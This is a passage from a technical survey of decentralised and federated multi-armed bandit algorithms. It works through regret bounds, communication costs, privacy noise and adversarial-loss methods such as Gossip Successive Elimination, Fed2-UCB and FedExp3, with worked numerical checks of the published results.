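p ≥ ½ + ½√(1 − (ε/(NT))^(2/(N−1))),

where the guarantee may fail with probability up to 7ε. This keeps the network connected in every round after burn-in with high probability. For T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, p must be at least 0.9999 with five agents, 0.972 with 16, 0.779 with 100 and 0.601 with 1,000. Liu and colleagues write that the requirement can approach 1 as either N or T grows. That is right for T, but more agents make the condition easier to meet, because a random network with many possible links is less likely to fall apart. The requirement never drops to ½ or below.

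In Xu and Klabjan's main tests, five agents chose between two arms. On a fixed complete network, DrFed-UCB improved the area under the regret curve by 132% relative to GoSInE, 158% relative to Gossip_UCB and 128% relative to Zhu and Liu's algorithm. An area can't shrink by more than 100%, so these percentages are presumably fractions of DrFed-UCB's own area, which would make the others' areas 2.3 to 2.6 times as large. GoSInE is a weak baseline because its designers assumed identical rewards. DrFed-UCB also had lower regret than Zhu and Liu's algorithm on random networks, but that test used p = 0.9, well below what the theorem requires for five agents.

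### Gossip Successive Elimination

Liu and colleagues do not need the network to be connected in any particular round. They also replace the UCB rule with elimination, which keeps the agents' counts close without a separate catch-up rule. Each agent starts with all K arms in its active set. In every round, agent i does the following:

1. It pulls the arm in its active set that it has pulled least.
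2. It updates its own average for that arm and its tracked estimate z_ik of each arm's network average.
3. It removes arm k if another active arm k′ satisfies z_ik′ − c_ik′ ≥ z_ik + c_ik, where c is the confidence radius.
4. It keeps only the arms that are also in the active sets of all neighbours it can reach in that round.

For example, if an agent with active arms A, B and C hears from a neighbour with A, C and D, both continue with A and C. An arm's removal spreads across the network, so the agents stop sampling it at nearly the same time. Accepting a neighbour's decision is safe because the first agent to remove an arm does so only when the evidence about the network average is strong, so with high probability the best arm stays in every active set.

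The radius has two parts:

c_ik = √(4 log T / (N n′)) + 4(√N + τ)/n′, with n′ = max{n_ik − KM, 1}.

The first part covers noise in the rewards, and the second covers gossip error. The agent cannot see how often the others have pulled the arm, so it subtracts KM from its own count to get a number that no other agent's count is likely to be below. Here

M = N⌈2 log(NT) / log(1/(1 − p))⌉.

The term in parentheses is enough rounds for any given link to work at least once, with high probability. News of a removal crosses fewer than N links, so it reaches every agent within M rounds. There are at most K removals, so the agents' active sets can differ for at most KM rounds in total.

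τ = ⌈2N log T / (pa)⌉ is the mixing time from the section on gossip, where a is the algebraic connectivity of the base graph. Changes in the local averages from the last τ rounds may not have spread yet. Each shifts an agent's average by at most about 1/n′, which determines the form of the second part of the radius.

### The regret bound

Liu and colleagues bound the total regret of all agents by a constant times

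Σ_k log T / Δ_k + N² log T / (pa) + KN² log T / p.

The sum runs over the inferior arms, Δ_k is the gap in network average, and a is λ_{N−1}(Lap(G)) in the paper's notation. The first term is the regret of a single learner with access to all the rewards. The second is the regret added by slow mixing, and the third is the regret added by waiting for removals to spread. The bound holds for any p above zero, and the network terms grow in proportion to 1/p when p is small.

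The second term is missing a factor of K. The bound for a single agent includes 16(√N + τ) for every inferior arm, so summing over arms and agents gives KN² log T / (pa). The third term may also need another factor of up to K if many inferior arms have large gaps, because the proof allows KM pulls for each inferior arm but the final sum includes KM only once.

The table evaluates the terms for 16 agents and five arms, with T = 10,000, p = 0.9 and gaps of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. These are typical of Liu and colleagues' synthetic experiment. The calculated values leave out the constants.

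| Term | Complete network | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 154 | 154 |
| Mixing, as published | 164 | 17,200 |
| Mixing, with the factor K | 819 | 86,000 |
| Waiting, as published | 13,100 | 13,100 |
| Waiting, complete-network version | 819 | – |

In a complete network, a removal has to cross only one link, so M can be N times smaller in that version. The cycle has an algebraic connectivity of 0.152 and the complete network has 16, so the cycle's mixing term is about 105 times as large.

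Agents that picked arms at random would lose about 40,000 in total over 10,000 rounds. On the cycle, the corrected mixing term alone is more than twice that. For the complete network, the bound with all its constants is about 38,000, so it guarantees little improvement over random play at this horizon. The bounds become useful over longer horizons because every term grows at most logarithmically, while the loss from random play grows linearly.

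The radius is also too wide for the algorithm to work well at this horizon. An agent would drop even the worst arm only after about 3,000 rounds on the complete network and more than 180,000 on the cycle. Until the first removal, the agents pull all arms equally often, so they lose as much per round as they would by choosing at random.

When p is unknown, Liu and colleagues have the agents estimate it during a burn-in phase, which they say preserves the regret bound. But the burn-in adds regret of order N log T / p², which on a complete network exceeds the other network terms once p is below about 1/K. With p = 0.04 and a horizon of T = 10,000 rounds, the burn-in could take up to about 92,000 rounds.

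### What no algorithm can avoid

Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It covers every algorithm whose regret grows no faster than some power T^s, with s below 1, on all problems with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. For large T, the total regret of such an algorithm is at least about

2(1 − s) Σ_k log T / Δ_k.

The proof changes one inferior arm so that it becomes the best by a small margin. The algorithm must behave differently in the original and changed problems, so the agents together have to pull that arm about log T / Δ_k² times to distinguish the two. The learning term in the upper bound is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

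This lower bound does not depend on the network, so it doesn't show whether the other two terms are necessary. Liu and colleagues argue informally that some such term is necessary. On a cycle, information from one agent takes about N/p rounds to reach all the others, and if all N agents lose reward in the meantime, the total loss is of order N²/p. Their mixing term for a cycle is much larger, growing as N⁴ log T / p even without the missing factor of K, because a shrinks like 1/N².

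Peng has since proved that network delay can cause unavoidable losses in the related problem where the best common arm changes over time. If messages take D rounds to reach everyone, the agents can be forced to lose an amount proportional to NDΔ at each change, where Δ is the gap. The proof uses agents with identical rewards, so the loss can occur even when the agents don't differ, because information about a change still has to cross the network.

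### What the experiments show

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues compare Gossip Successive Elimination with DrFed-UCB on a complete base graph with p = 0.9. They use 16 agents, five arms and 10,000 rounds, and average over 20 runs. A second test uses film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with 20 users as agents and five genres as arms. Gossip Successive Elimination had lower regret in both, and its regret almost stopped growing after the early rounds.

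Liu and colleagues chose p = 0.9 to suit DrFed-UCB, but with 16 agents and 10,000 rounds, that algorithm's theorem guarantees nothing unless p is at least 0.959. The comparison shows which algorithm did better in these tests, but it does not test DrFed-UCB under the conditions of its theorem. The synthetic test is also limited because all agents share the same best arm, as mentioned earlier.

Two further experiments tested the shape of the bound. In the first, Liu and colleagues varied p between 0.04 and 0.18 on a complete base graph. Regret scaled as p^(−0.93), close to the 1/p scaling of the network terms, so halving the number of messages roughly doubles regret in this range.

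In the second, they kept p at 0.9 and linked each agent to between 2 and 14 others in a ring-like pattern. The table gives the connectivity a for 16 agents linked to their nearest neighbours. These values match the paper's except in the first two rows, where the paper has 0.1716 and 1.39, apparently by mistake.

| Neighbours per agent | Connectivity a | Reported regret | 105 + 98/a |
|---|---|---|---|
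| 2 | 0.152 | 751 | 749 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 256 | 238 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 166 | 155 |
| 8 | 3.97 | 134 | 130 |
| 10 | 6.74 | 122 | 120 |
| 12 | 10.15 | 115 | 115 |
| 14 | 14.00 | 112 | 112 |

The formula in the last column, a fixed term plus a term proportional to 1/a, matches every result to within 7%. This is good evidence for the form of the mixing term. It also suggests that a few extra links bring most of the benefit. Going from two neighbours to six cuts regret by 78%, and going from six to 14 cuts it by a further 32%.

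The results do not confirm the guarantee, however, because the simulations seem to have used a narrower radius than the paper prescribes. Assuming the same rewards and horizon as in the main experiment, agents on the cycle could not remove any arm within 10,000 rounds with the prescribed radius. Each agent's regret would be about 2,500, more than three times the reported figure. With 14 neighbours, each agent would have to pull every arm 880 times before it could remove one, incurring regret of about 1,100, compared with the reported 112.

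### Groups of similar agents

All these algorithms treat every agent as different, even if many of them have the same rewards. Xu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits on Stochastic Block Models*, divide the N agents into C clusters. Agents in the same cluster have the same expected rewards, so C = 1 makes all agents' expected rewards identical, while C = N allows every agent to differ. The probability that two agents are linked depends on their clusters. In one example, a content delivery network, servers with similar users form a cluster, and all servers together look for the best policy for storing content.

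Clusters can solve much of the problem of unequal sampling, because an agent with few samples can pool them with those of the other agents in its cluster. Suppose the ten agents from the first table form two clusters of five, and one agent has pulled an arm 10 times while the others have pulled it 1,000 times each. If each cluster pools its samples and the network averages the two results, the standard error is 0.0053, compared with 0.0165 without pooling.

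The UCB-SBM algorithm, as printed, does not fully use this advantage. It adds up the pulls within each cluster to calculate the confidence radius, but gives each member's average equal weight in the cluster's estimate. In the example, the standard error would still be 0.0165, although the radius would shrink as if the samples had been pooled. The catch-up rule might not help either, because it compares cluster totals and can miss a single member that has fallen behind. Weighting each member's average by its number of pulls would fix this.

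Xu and colleagues prove that regret is of order log T and that its total across agents grows in proportion to C instead of N. They give the total for the earlier DrFed-UCB as N² log T, while Liu and colleagues give the bound for the same algorithm as N log T / Δ summed over arms. In the simulations, UCB-SBM reduced regret by at least 68.69%.

Clusters also relax the requirement on links, since one member can pass on information for its whole cluster. As T grows, the required probability of a link between agents in different clusters can stay below about 1.6C²/N², which is 0.016 for 50 agents in five clusters, while the probability required for DrFed-UCB approaches 1. However, several results assume that links within a cluster always work, so they suit networks with reliable local connections and unreliable long-distance ones. Agents may know the clusters in advance or infer them from their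 rewards and links, but inferring them requires further assumptions about how much the link probabilities differ.

### Sampling equally when rewards change

If rewards change over time, equal counts are not enough, because the agents may have collected their samples at different times. The fresh comparisons in Peng's algorithm avoid this problem because all agents sample the arms in the same rounds. In each block of a comparison, every agent pulls every remaining arm h times in its own random order, so a change during the block does not systematically favour any arm. The agents forward individual records labelled with their source instead of mixing them by gossip. Each agent can then discard duplicates, which keeps the agents' weights equal.

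Repeating the comparison every P rounds adds regret of order NK(h + D)T/P, where D is again the number of rounds that messages need to reach everyone. A larger P reduces this regret, but the agents then take longer to notice that the best arm has changed, which adds regret of about NP per change. With S changes, the sum of these two terms is smallest when P is about √(K(h + D)T/S), and both then grow as √T. A variant uses short test samples and runs a full comparison only if the current arm looks doubtful. This reduces the regret from monitoring, but that regret is still proportional to T/P.

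## What does a central server make possible?

A central server removes the delay of passing information from neighbour to neighbour. The agents, which this literature calls clients, send summaries of their data to the server, which averages them exactly and sends the result back to everyone. The regret bounds therefore no longer depend on mixing times or spectral gaps. The remaining penalty is for communication, and Shi and Shen's definition of regret adds C for each message.

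### When the clients are the whole population

In Shi and Shen's exact model, the global mean of an arm is its average over a fixed group of N clients. Their algorithm for this model, Fed1-UCB, works in phases:

1. Every client pulls each remaining arm the same number of times.
2. Every client sends the server its average reward for each of these arms.
3. The server averages the clients' values and drops every arm whose upper confidence bound lies below the best arm's lower bound.
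4. The server sends the list of dropped arms to all clients.

Because the server sets the number of pulls, no client falls behind and the algorithm needs no catch-up rule. After each client has pulled an arm n times, the confidence radius is √(6σ² log T / (Nn)), where σ measures the noise in a single reward. An arm with gap Δ_k is therefore eliminated once the clients have together pulled it about 96σ² log T / Δ_k² times. This total does not depend on N, so adding clients eliminates the arm sooner but leaves the total reward lost across all clients about the same.

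The number of messages depends on how long the phases are. In Shi and Shen's main simulation, σ is 0.5, the smallest gap is 0.02 and there are five clients, so the formula requires 60,000 log T pulls of the runner-up. If each client pulls every arm 10 log T times per phase, as in the simulation, this takes 1,200 phases. If the phases instead start at 2 log T pulls and double each time, 13 phases are enough. The last phase may overshoot, but this at most roughly doubles the number of pulls.

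In the simulation, the globally best arm is not the best arm for any of the five clients, a case that several experiments in earlier sections left out. Excluding the penalty for messages, Fed1-UCB had almost the same regret as a single learner that could observe global rewards. With ten clients, the total regret was about the same, but the clients found the globally best arm sooner.

### When the clients are only a sample

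The base station choosing a radio channel can only collect data from the phones that happen to be in its area. Shi and Shen's approximate model treats each client's mean for an arm as a random draw from a distribution centred on the arm's global mean with spread σ_c, so the average over the participating clients contains a sampling error.

If this error ranks the wrong arm first, more pulls cannot correct it. The clients' estimates converge to the average of the sample, so they settle on the arm that is best for the sample and incur regret equal to its gap in every later round. The same thing happens to a group of agents cut off from the rest of a network.

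Suppose two channels have global means of 0.72 and 0.70, and each phone's own means are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 0.1. (Shi and Shen use the same gap and spread in an experiment with ten channels.) The difference between the two sample averages then has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(2/N). For the table, also suppose that the phones have exact values for their own means and always play the channel with the higher sample average.

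| Clients | Chance of a wrong ranking | Expected regret per client over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 65 |
| 50 | 16% | 32 |
| 200 | 2.3% | 4.6 |
| 500 | 0.08% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0008 |

Shi and Shen prove that the chance of a wrong ranking falls exponentially with the number of clients, but the rate stated in their theorem is too fast. The theorem gives exp(−NΔ²/σ_c²), but the proof only supports exp(−NΔ²/(8σ_c²)), and the true rate for normally distributed means is exp(−NΔ²/(4σ_c²)). For 1,000 clients, the published expression is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, a trillion times smaller than the actual chance in the table.

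The server cannot calculate in advance how many clients it needs, because the number depends on the unknown gap. Halving the gap to 0.01 would require four times as many clients for the same chance of error. Recruiting every client is a poor solution, because each additional client sends messages and pulls bad arms.

### Adding clients over time

Shi and Shen's algorithm for this model, Fed2-UCB, starts with two clients and adds 4, 8, 16 and so on in later phases. In each phase, every client pulls each remaining arm κ times. The server uses the radius

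√(6σ²η log T) + √(6σ_c² log T / N_p),

where N_p is the number of clients in phase p. The first term covers noise in the rewards. Clients that joined later have fewer pulls, and η accounts for this in the same way as the variance formula for unequal sampling in the previous section. The second term covers the risk of an unrepresentative sample. The server drops an arm only when its estimate is clearly lower after allowing for both, so it recruits few clients when the gaps are large and many when they are small.

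In the example with two channels, about 700 clients would be enough to reduce the chance of a wrong ranking to 1 in 10,000. But with a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the second term alone could require about 22,100 clients before Fed2-UCB's guarantee applies. Since the number of clients doubles, the server would reach that number in 14 phases.

The regret is at most of order

Σ_k (σ + √κ σ_c)² log T / Δ_k + C(σ/√κ + σ_c)² log T / Δ²,

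where Δ is the smallest gap. A larger κ reduces the second term, the cost of messages, because each client contributes better estimates and the server needs fewer clients. But it increases the first term, because many of the pulls go into measuring the same clients more precisely when the server would learn more from new ones. In a test over 10,000 rounds, κ = 50 gave lower regret than 10 or 100. Doubling the recruitment matters too. If the server added a constant number of clients per phase, the bound would grow as log² T.

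Using too few or too many clients can increase regret. In an experiment on film ratings, Shi and Shen treated 2,113 MovieLens users as clients and 100 groups of films as arms, with a gap of only about 0.005. With 200 fixed clients, regret kept growing because the group they liked best was not the best across all users. With all 2,113 clients, the algorithm found the best group but incurred high regret. Fed2-UCB had much lower regret than in either case.

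### How rarely clients can communicate

Reddy and colleagues instead measure an algorithm by its number of pulls plus a penalty of C for every number that a client sends. Their algorithm, FedElim, stops once it has identified the best arms with an error probability of at most δ. In each pass, a client pulls each remaining arm once, but it reports to the server only after passes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

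Waiting for the next report wastes some pulls, but it keeps the number of reports growing only logarithmically with the number of passes. If the server could have dropped an arm after n passes, the next report comes before pass 2n, so the client pulls the arm at most twice as many times as necessary.

In the earlier example with three clients and four arms, FedElim's bound for δ = 0.01 implies that the server may need up to about 21,300 passes to separate the arms. A client that reported after every pass would send about 21,300 numbers per arm. With the doubling schedule, it sends 16, the last after pass 32,768. If sending one number counts as ten pulls, the messages add less than 1% to the total.

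Reddy and colleagues prove that FedElim needs at most twice the upper bound on pulls for a version that reports after every pass, and that its total cost is at most three times that bound if C is small compared with the number of pulls. The stated condition on C uses natural logarithms and strictly gives a factor of about 3.4. It gives 3 if the logarithms are to base 2 and rounded up. As δ shrinks, the number of pulls grows much faster than the number of messages, so the total-cost factor approaches two for any fixed C.

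Agents could instead report at regular intervals, but the best interval depends on C and on the unknown gaps. In the simulation with C = 10, the best interval was about 100 passes, and FedElim did almost as well without being given that interval. On film ratings from 38 countries, with 20 genres as arms, FedElim had a lower total cost than every regular interval tested.

*Federated Best Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Clients* (Chen, Karthik and colleagues, 2022) shows that an algorithm cannot communicate much less often than this if its expected running time is to stay within a constant factor of the lower bound on every problem. The ratio between successive reporting times must be bounded. Suppose clients reported in rounds 2, 16, 512, 65,536 and 33,554,432, which are 2 raised to successive square numbers. A problem that needs 70,000 rounds of data would just miss the fourth report,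 and the clients would continue until the fifth, about 480 times as long as necessary.

In their own algorithm, the clients report to the server in rounds (1 + λ)^r, rounded up, for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For small δ, the running time is within a factor of 2(1 + λ) of the lower bound. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 reduces this factor from 4 to 2.2, but the clients send about seven times as many reports. Greater certainty requires few extra reports. With λ = 1, reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles the running time and adds about one report.

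The number of communications can also be logarithmic in T when rewards are linear. *Scaling Federated Linear Contextual Bandits via Sketching* (2026) gives a bound proportional to the number of features and to log T in a setting where the available actions can change from round to round.

### Clients that can reach only some arms

Chen and colleagues also consider the case where each client can pull only some of the arms, like a retailer that stocks only some brands. An arm's value is its average over the clients that can pull it, and each client's goal is to find the highest-value arm among those it can pull. The server sends all clients the same list of K weights, and each client divides its pulls among its own arms in proportion to their weights.

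Chen and colleagues justify the average as a way to cancel clients' biases, such as one retailer's customers giving higher ratings than another's. But this works only if similar groups of clients can reach each arm. Suppose retailer 1 has generous customers who rate brand A at 4 and brand B at 4.5, while retailer 2 sells only brand B, which its strict customers rate at 3. Brand A then averages 4 and brand B averages 3.75. The algorithm would rank A above B for retailer 1, although its customers, the only ones who rated both, gave B the higher rating.

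### Continuous choices

Some choices, such as the dose of a drug, have no finite list of options, and the reward need not be linear in the dose. *Federated X-Armed Bandit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) handles such choices by dividing the range of options into ever smaller regions. Every client tests a point in each remaining region equally often. The server averages the results, drops regions that cannot contain the best option, and splits the others.

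Suppose one hospital's reward for a dose x between 0 and 1 is 1 − (x − 0.3)² and another's is 1 − (x − 0.7)². Their local optima are 0.3 and 0.7, but the average reward is 0.96 − (x − 0.5)², so the global optimum is 0.5. If the hospitals split the range into quarters and test the midpoints, the average reward is 0.819 at the outer midpoints and 0.944 at the inner ones. If the server is given a guarantee that no dose in a quarter beats its midpoint by more than 0.08, it can drop the outer quarters once the confidence radius is below about 0.022.

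This kind of smoothness has to hold only for the average reward, and only near the optimum. The clients' own reward functions can be irregular and even discontinuous.

How well the method works depends on d, the near-optimality dimension, which here does not mean the number of features. It measures how the number of nearly optimal regions grows as the regions get smaller, and it is 0 if that number stays bounded. Ignoring logarithms, regret per client is of order

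N^(−1/(d+2)) × T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

With d = 0 this is √(T/N), so 100 clients reduce each client's regret by a factor of 10, compared with a factor of about 3 when d = 2.

The paper's bounds give logarithmic communication only for d = 0, although the abstract calls it logarithmic without stating this restriction. Clients must report an average for every surviving region, and for larger d the number of reports per client grows as T^(d/(d+2)). Over a million rounds, that is about 100 reports per client for d = 1 and about 1,000 for d = 2, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

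### How client differences limit local steps

In the methods above, clients collect data between messages but leave decisions about the global optimum to the server. Each client could also use its own feedback to keep improving its choices between messages. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (Patel, 2025) analyses this for linear losses that an adversary can change in every round. The results first appeared at a conference in 2023.

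In the main algorithm, each client tries two nearby actions per round, x + δu and x − δu, where u is a random direction and δ is a small step. The client estimates the slope from the difference between the two losses and moves its action x downhill. After m such rounds, the server averages the clients' actions, and all clients continue from the average. Between averages, each client follows its own losses, so the actions drift apart, and they drift faster if the clients' losses differ more.

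Let G be the greatest length of a loss vector, B the greatest length of the comparison action, and ζ the largest root-mean-square distance between the clients' loss vectors and their average in any round. For m > 1, regret per client is of order

GB√T × [1 + √(d/N) + √(ζ/G) × (dm)^(1/4) + (ζ/G)√m],

where d is again the number of features. The last two terms are the price of communicating rarely, and both vanish if the clients' losses are identical. They do not exceed the larger of the first two terms as long as

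m ≤ (G/ζ)² × max{1/d, d/N²}.

For ten clients and 20 features, a difference of ζ = 0.1G allows 20 local steps between messages. Halving the difference allows 80. (Patel's printed condition uses the smaller of 1/d and d/N², which would allow only 5 and 20, but the regret bound supports the larger one.)

This benefit depends on the feedback. If clients can try only one action per round, the bound contains an extra term of order √d × m^(1/4) in the brackets, even when their losses are identical. Long gaps between messages can then be harmful even when clients differ only slightly.

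The results do not carry over directly to the shared objective, because Patel counts each client's own loss at its action, not the network's average loss there. Under this definition, clients that never communicate can keep regret at order GB√(dT), since each can do at least about as well on its own losses as any common action would. Communication only reduces the noise in the slope estimates. In the example, communicating in every round lowers the factor multiplying GB√T from about 4.5 to 2.4. But with the global parameter, regret without communication can grow linearly with T.

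### What privacy adds to regret

Sending averages instead of individual rewards hides some information but doesn't guarantee privacy. For example, a hospital that reports its average before and after adding one patient reveals that patient's outcome. Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee. A message is ε-differentially private if changing any single reward changes the probability of any possible message by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

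*Privacy-Preserving Communication-Efficient Federated Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Song, 2021) achieves this by adding random noise. The average of n rewards between 0 and 1 changes by at most 1/n if one reward changes, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/(nε) is enough. Each client adds noise only to the average of its new rewards, then combines the result with its earlier noisy averages, so each reward enters only one noisy calculation. The phases double in length, so the clients add noise only about log T times.

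According to Li and Song, their privacy term grows as log^1.5 T, compared with log^2.5 T for earlier methods that add noise every round, including Zhu and colleagues' gossip algorithm. The guarantee protects individual rewards but doesn't hide a client's typical reward, which the server has to learn.

With a server, Li and Song's bound on total regret is of order

max{Σ_k log T / Δ_k, K log^1.5 T / (√N ε)},

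leaving out smaller logarithms. The second entry seems to show that privacy becomes cheaper in total as clients join. But the algorithm uses noise of scale 1/(Nnε), which is N times smaller than ε-privacy requires, and the theorem accordingly guarantees only Nε-privacy. In the experiments with 50 clients, the setting ε = 0.1 corresponds to a guarantee of 5, which allows a probability to change by a factor of almost 150.

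If we write ε′ = Nε for the privacy level that clients actually get, the second entry becomes √N K log^1.5 T / ε′. For a fixed ε′, this part of the total regret therefore grows with the number of clients N, but the amount per client falls as 1/√N because the noise partly averages out.

Privacy adds little regret when the arms are hard to tell apart, because the clients need so many samples that the privacy noise hardly matters. For 50 clients, 10,000 rounds and ε′ = 1, the learning term is larger than the privacy term if the gaps between the arms' mean rewards are below about 0.05, ignoring constants.

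Researchers now know more precisely how much privacy increases a single learner's regret. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds that match for long horizons up to a constant factor arbitrarily close to 1. For adversarial rewards, *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits* (2025) reduces the upper bound from √(KT log K)/ε to √(KT/ε). At ε = 0.01, privacy then multiplies the bound by 10 instead of 100, ignoring the logarithm.

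All this assumes that clients are willing to report. In *Pay to Learn, Share to Earn* (2026), players buy information from the server and the price counts towards their regret.

### Privacy without a server, and the cost of waiting

Li and Song also study a decentralised design and a hybrid one. In the decentralised design, agents forward their noisy averages until everyone has a copy. In the hybrid design, agents send their averages to one member of their cluster, and only that member contacts the server. The noise is the same in all three designs, so privacy adds the same term to each bound. They differ in the number of messages and in how long agents wait for them.

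While agents wait, they play the arm that looks best in their own data. With identical rewards, this adds at most about N(D − 1) to total regret, where D is the longest distance between two agents. In the hybrid design, D is the longest distance within any cluster.

When rewards differ between agents, an agent's favourite arm may be the wrong one for the network, but the loss stays small because agents play their favourites only while they wait. There are at most about log T exchanges, each taking at most D − 1 extra rounds, so the total loss is of order N(D − 1) log T. On a cycle of 50 agents, where D is 25, a smallest gap of 0.1 requires about five exchanges, or 120 rounds of waiting. If an agent's favourite reduces the network's reward by 0.15 per round, playing it for those 120 rounds loses 18, compared with 1,500 over 10,000 rounds.

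A small restriction would remove the factor of log T: agents would choose their favourite only from the arms that survived the last exchange. The favourite's network gap would then be at most about 2 × 2^(−r) after r exchanges, so the losses from waiting would halve with each exchange and add up to at most about 3(D − 1) per agent, whatever the horizon.

Li and Song prove their main theorems for identical rewards, then extend them to different rewards with a short argument. For the hybrid design, that argument holds only if the clusters are the same size, because the algorithm averages the agents within each cluster and then weights every cluster equally. In one experiment with identical rewards, the clusters range from 6 to 63 agents. If the rewards differed, an agent in the smallest cluster would count more than ten times as much as one in the largest, and the agents could settle on the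 wrong arm. Weighting each cluster by its size would fix this.

In simulations where agents had different rewards, the design with a server had the lowest regret, followed by the hybrid and then the decentralised design, as expected from their waiting times.

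## What is the lowest regret possible when rewards can change arbitrarily?

Most of the algorithms so far assume that each agent's expected rewards stay fixed. Yi and Vojnovic drop this assumption. In news recommendation, one of their examples, football articles may be the most popular during the World Cup and less so afterwards.

Researchers model arbitrary changes in rewards with an adversary. Before the first round, the adversary sets a loss between 0 and 1 for every agent, arm and round. It may know the agents' algorithm but not the outcomes of their random choices. This literature uses losses instead of rewards, where a loss is 1 minus the reward.

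### Regret against one fixed arm

Let ℓ_{i,t}(k) be agent i's loss from arm k in round t. The network's loss from that arm is the average over agents,

ℓ̄_t(k) = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_{i,t}(k).

If agent i plays arm A_{i,t}, it sees only its own loss from that arm. Its regret is

R_i(T) = E[Σ_t ℓ̄_t(A_{i,t})] − min_k Σ_t ℓ̄_t(k),

where the expectation is over the agents' random choices.

Regret is measured against the best single arm for the whole horizon. Suppose arm A has a network loss of 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, while arm B always has a loss of 0.4. B is the best fixed arm, and its total loss is 0.4T. An agent that switched from A to B halfway would lose only 0.2T, so its regret would be negative. Low regret therefore doesn't mean that agents keep up with every change. Peng's algorithm, by contrast, has to match the best arm as it changes.

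Deterministic rules such as UCB fail against an adversary that knows the rule. The adversary can predict which arm a learner will pull next and give that arm a loss of 1 and all others a loss of 0. Over T rounds the learner loses T, but at least one of the K arms has a total loss of at most T/K. Agents therefore choose their arms at random, and agent i plays arm k in round t with probability p_{i,t}(k).

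### Importance weighting

An agent that sees one loss per round still needs estimates for all K arms. Importance weighting divides the observed loss by the probability of playing that arm and sets the other estimates to zero:

ℓ̂_{i,t}(k) = ℓ_{i,t}(k) / p_{i,t}(k) if agent i plays arm k, and 0 otherwise.

If an agent plays an arm with probability 0.05 and the arm's loss is 0.4, the estimate is 8 when the agent plays the arm and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. The average of the agents' estimates also has the right mean, even if some agents play the arm far more often than others. Agents therefore need no catch-up rule, but the estimates are very noisy. At a probability of 0.001, the same loss would produce an estimate of 400.

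Despite this noise, a single learner can achieve regret of order √(KT log K) with the standard algorithm, Exp3. Exp3 adds up the loss estimates for each arm and plays arm k with probability p(k) proportional to exp(−η × total for arm k), where η is the learning rate. The regret analysis multiplies each squared estimate ℓ̂(k)² by p(k), and the mean of this product is at most 1 because large estimates are rare.

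In a network, the regret analysis multiplies one agent's probabilities by the squares of another agent's importance-weighted reward estimates. If agent 1 plays an arm with probability 0.5 and agent 2 plays it with probability 0.001, the mean of this product can be as high as 500. The agents' policies therefore have to stay similar for the noise to be harmless.

### Gossip in every round

In Yi and Vojnovic's algorithm, FedExp3, each agent does the following in every round:

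1. With probability γ it picks an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it follows the Exp3 rule.
2. It computes importance-weighted estimates from the loss it sees.
3. It averages its running totals with its neighbours' totals and adds its new estimates.

The agents exchange only these totals. Yi and Vojnovic thus show that every agent can have sublinear regret without sharing its choices or losses, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had left as an open question.

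An estimate can be as large as K/γ, and a single round of gossip hardly spreads it across a slow network. Yi and Vojnovic show that an agent's totals can differ from the network average by up to CK/γ, where

C = min{2 log T + log N, √N}/ρ + 3.

On a 50-agent cycle with weights of 1/3, C is about 1,350. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, their regret bound is then

log K/η + ηCK²T/γ + γT.

The first term is the regret from learning slowly, the second comes from disagreement between agents, and the third from random exploration. More exploration reduces disagreement but uses more rounds for random actions. The best tradeoff sets γ proportional to (CK² log K / T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order ρ^(−1/3)(KT)^(2/3), up to logarithms.

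With ten arms on the 50-agent cycle, the prescribed exploration rate γ exceeds 1 for the first 310,000 rounds, so the agents would have to choose arms entirely at random during that time. In the millionth round, γ is still 0.68.

However, the exponent 2/3 comes from the analysis and tuning, not from gossiping in every round. The analysis bounds the disagreement term using the largest possible estimate, K/γ, but the expected size of an estimate is at most K. Each agent's policy depends only on earlier rounds, so the proof can use the expected size instead, and the disagreement term becomes ηCKT. The agents then need to explore only enough to keep their policies within a constant factor of one another, and γ = 2ηCK is sufficient. With η of order 1/√(CKT), the regret is of order √(KT/ρ), up to logarithmic factors. Hu, Wang and Chen also prove regret of order √T, using a different algorithm,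 in *A Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Federated Bandits*.

Yi and Vojnovic's synthetic experiment has 36 agents, 20 arms and 3,000 rounds. In each round, a random half of the agents receive losses and the others receive zero. FedExp3's regret grew more slowly than T and was roughly proportional to ρ^(−1/3) across networks. But expected losses are the same for every agent and in every round, so the experiment doesn't test differences between agents or changes over time. The theorem's γ would also exceed 1 throughout, even on a complete network, so the simulated agents presumably explored less than the theorem requires.

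A second experiment, which is closer to the problem, uses film ratings from 3,364 MovieLens users in chronological order, with 20 genres as arms. On all three networks tested, FedExp3 had much lower regret than Zhu and colleagues' Gossip_UCB, which assumes fixed reward distributions.

### Learning in blocks

Qiu and colleagues let the agents finish averaging one set of estimates before they learn from it. They divide the T rounds into blocks of B rounds. In each block, an agent does the following:

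1. It gets a policy p′ from its learning algorithm and mixes in uniform exploration with probability 1/T, so that p(k) = (1 − 1/T)p′(k) + 1/(KT).
2. It draws an arm from this policy in every round of the block and adds up its importance-weighted estimates.
3. During the same rounds, it runs accelerated gossip on the sums from the previous block.
4. At the end of the block, it gives the averaged sums to its learning algorithm. Its own new sums become the starting values for the next round of averaging.

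The agents get the results of block 1 only at the end of block 2, in time for block 3, so the learning algorithm must tolerate a delay of one block. Qiu and colleagues run two copies of the exponential-weights rule, one for odd blocks and one for even blocks. Each copy has the results of its last block before it acts again, so the delay doesn't affect it. Any other bandit algorithm that tolerates delays could replace the two copies.

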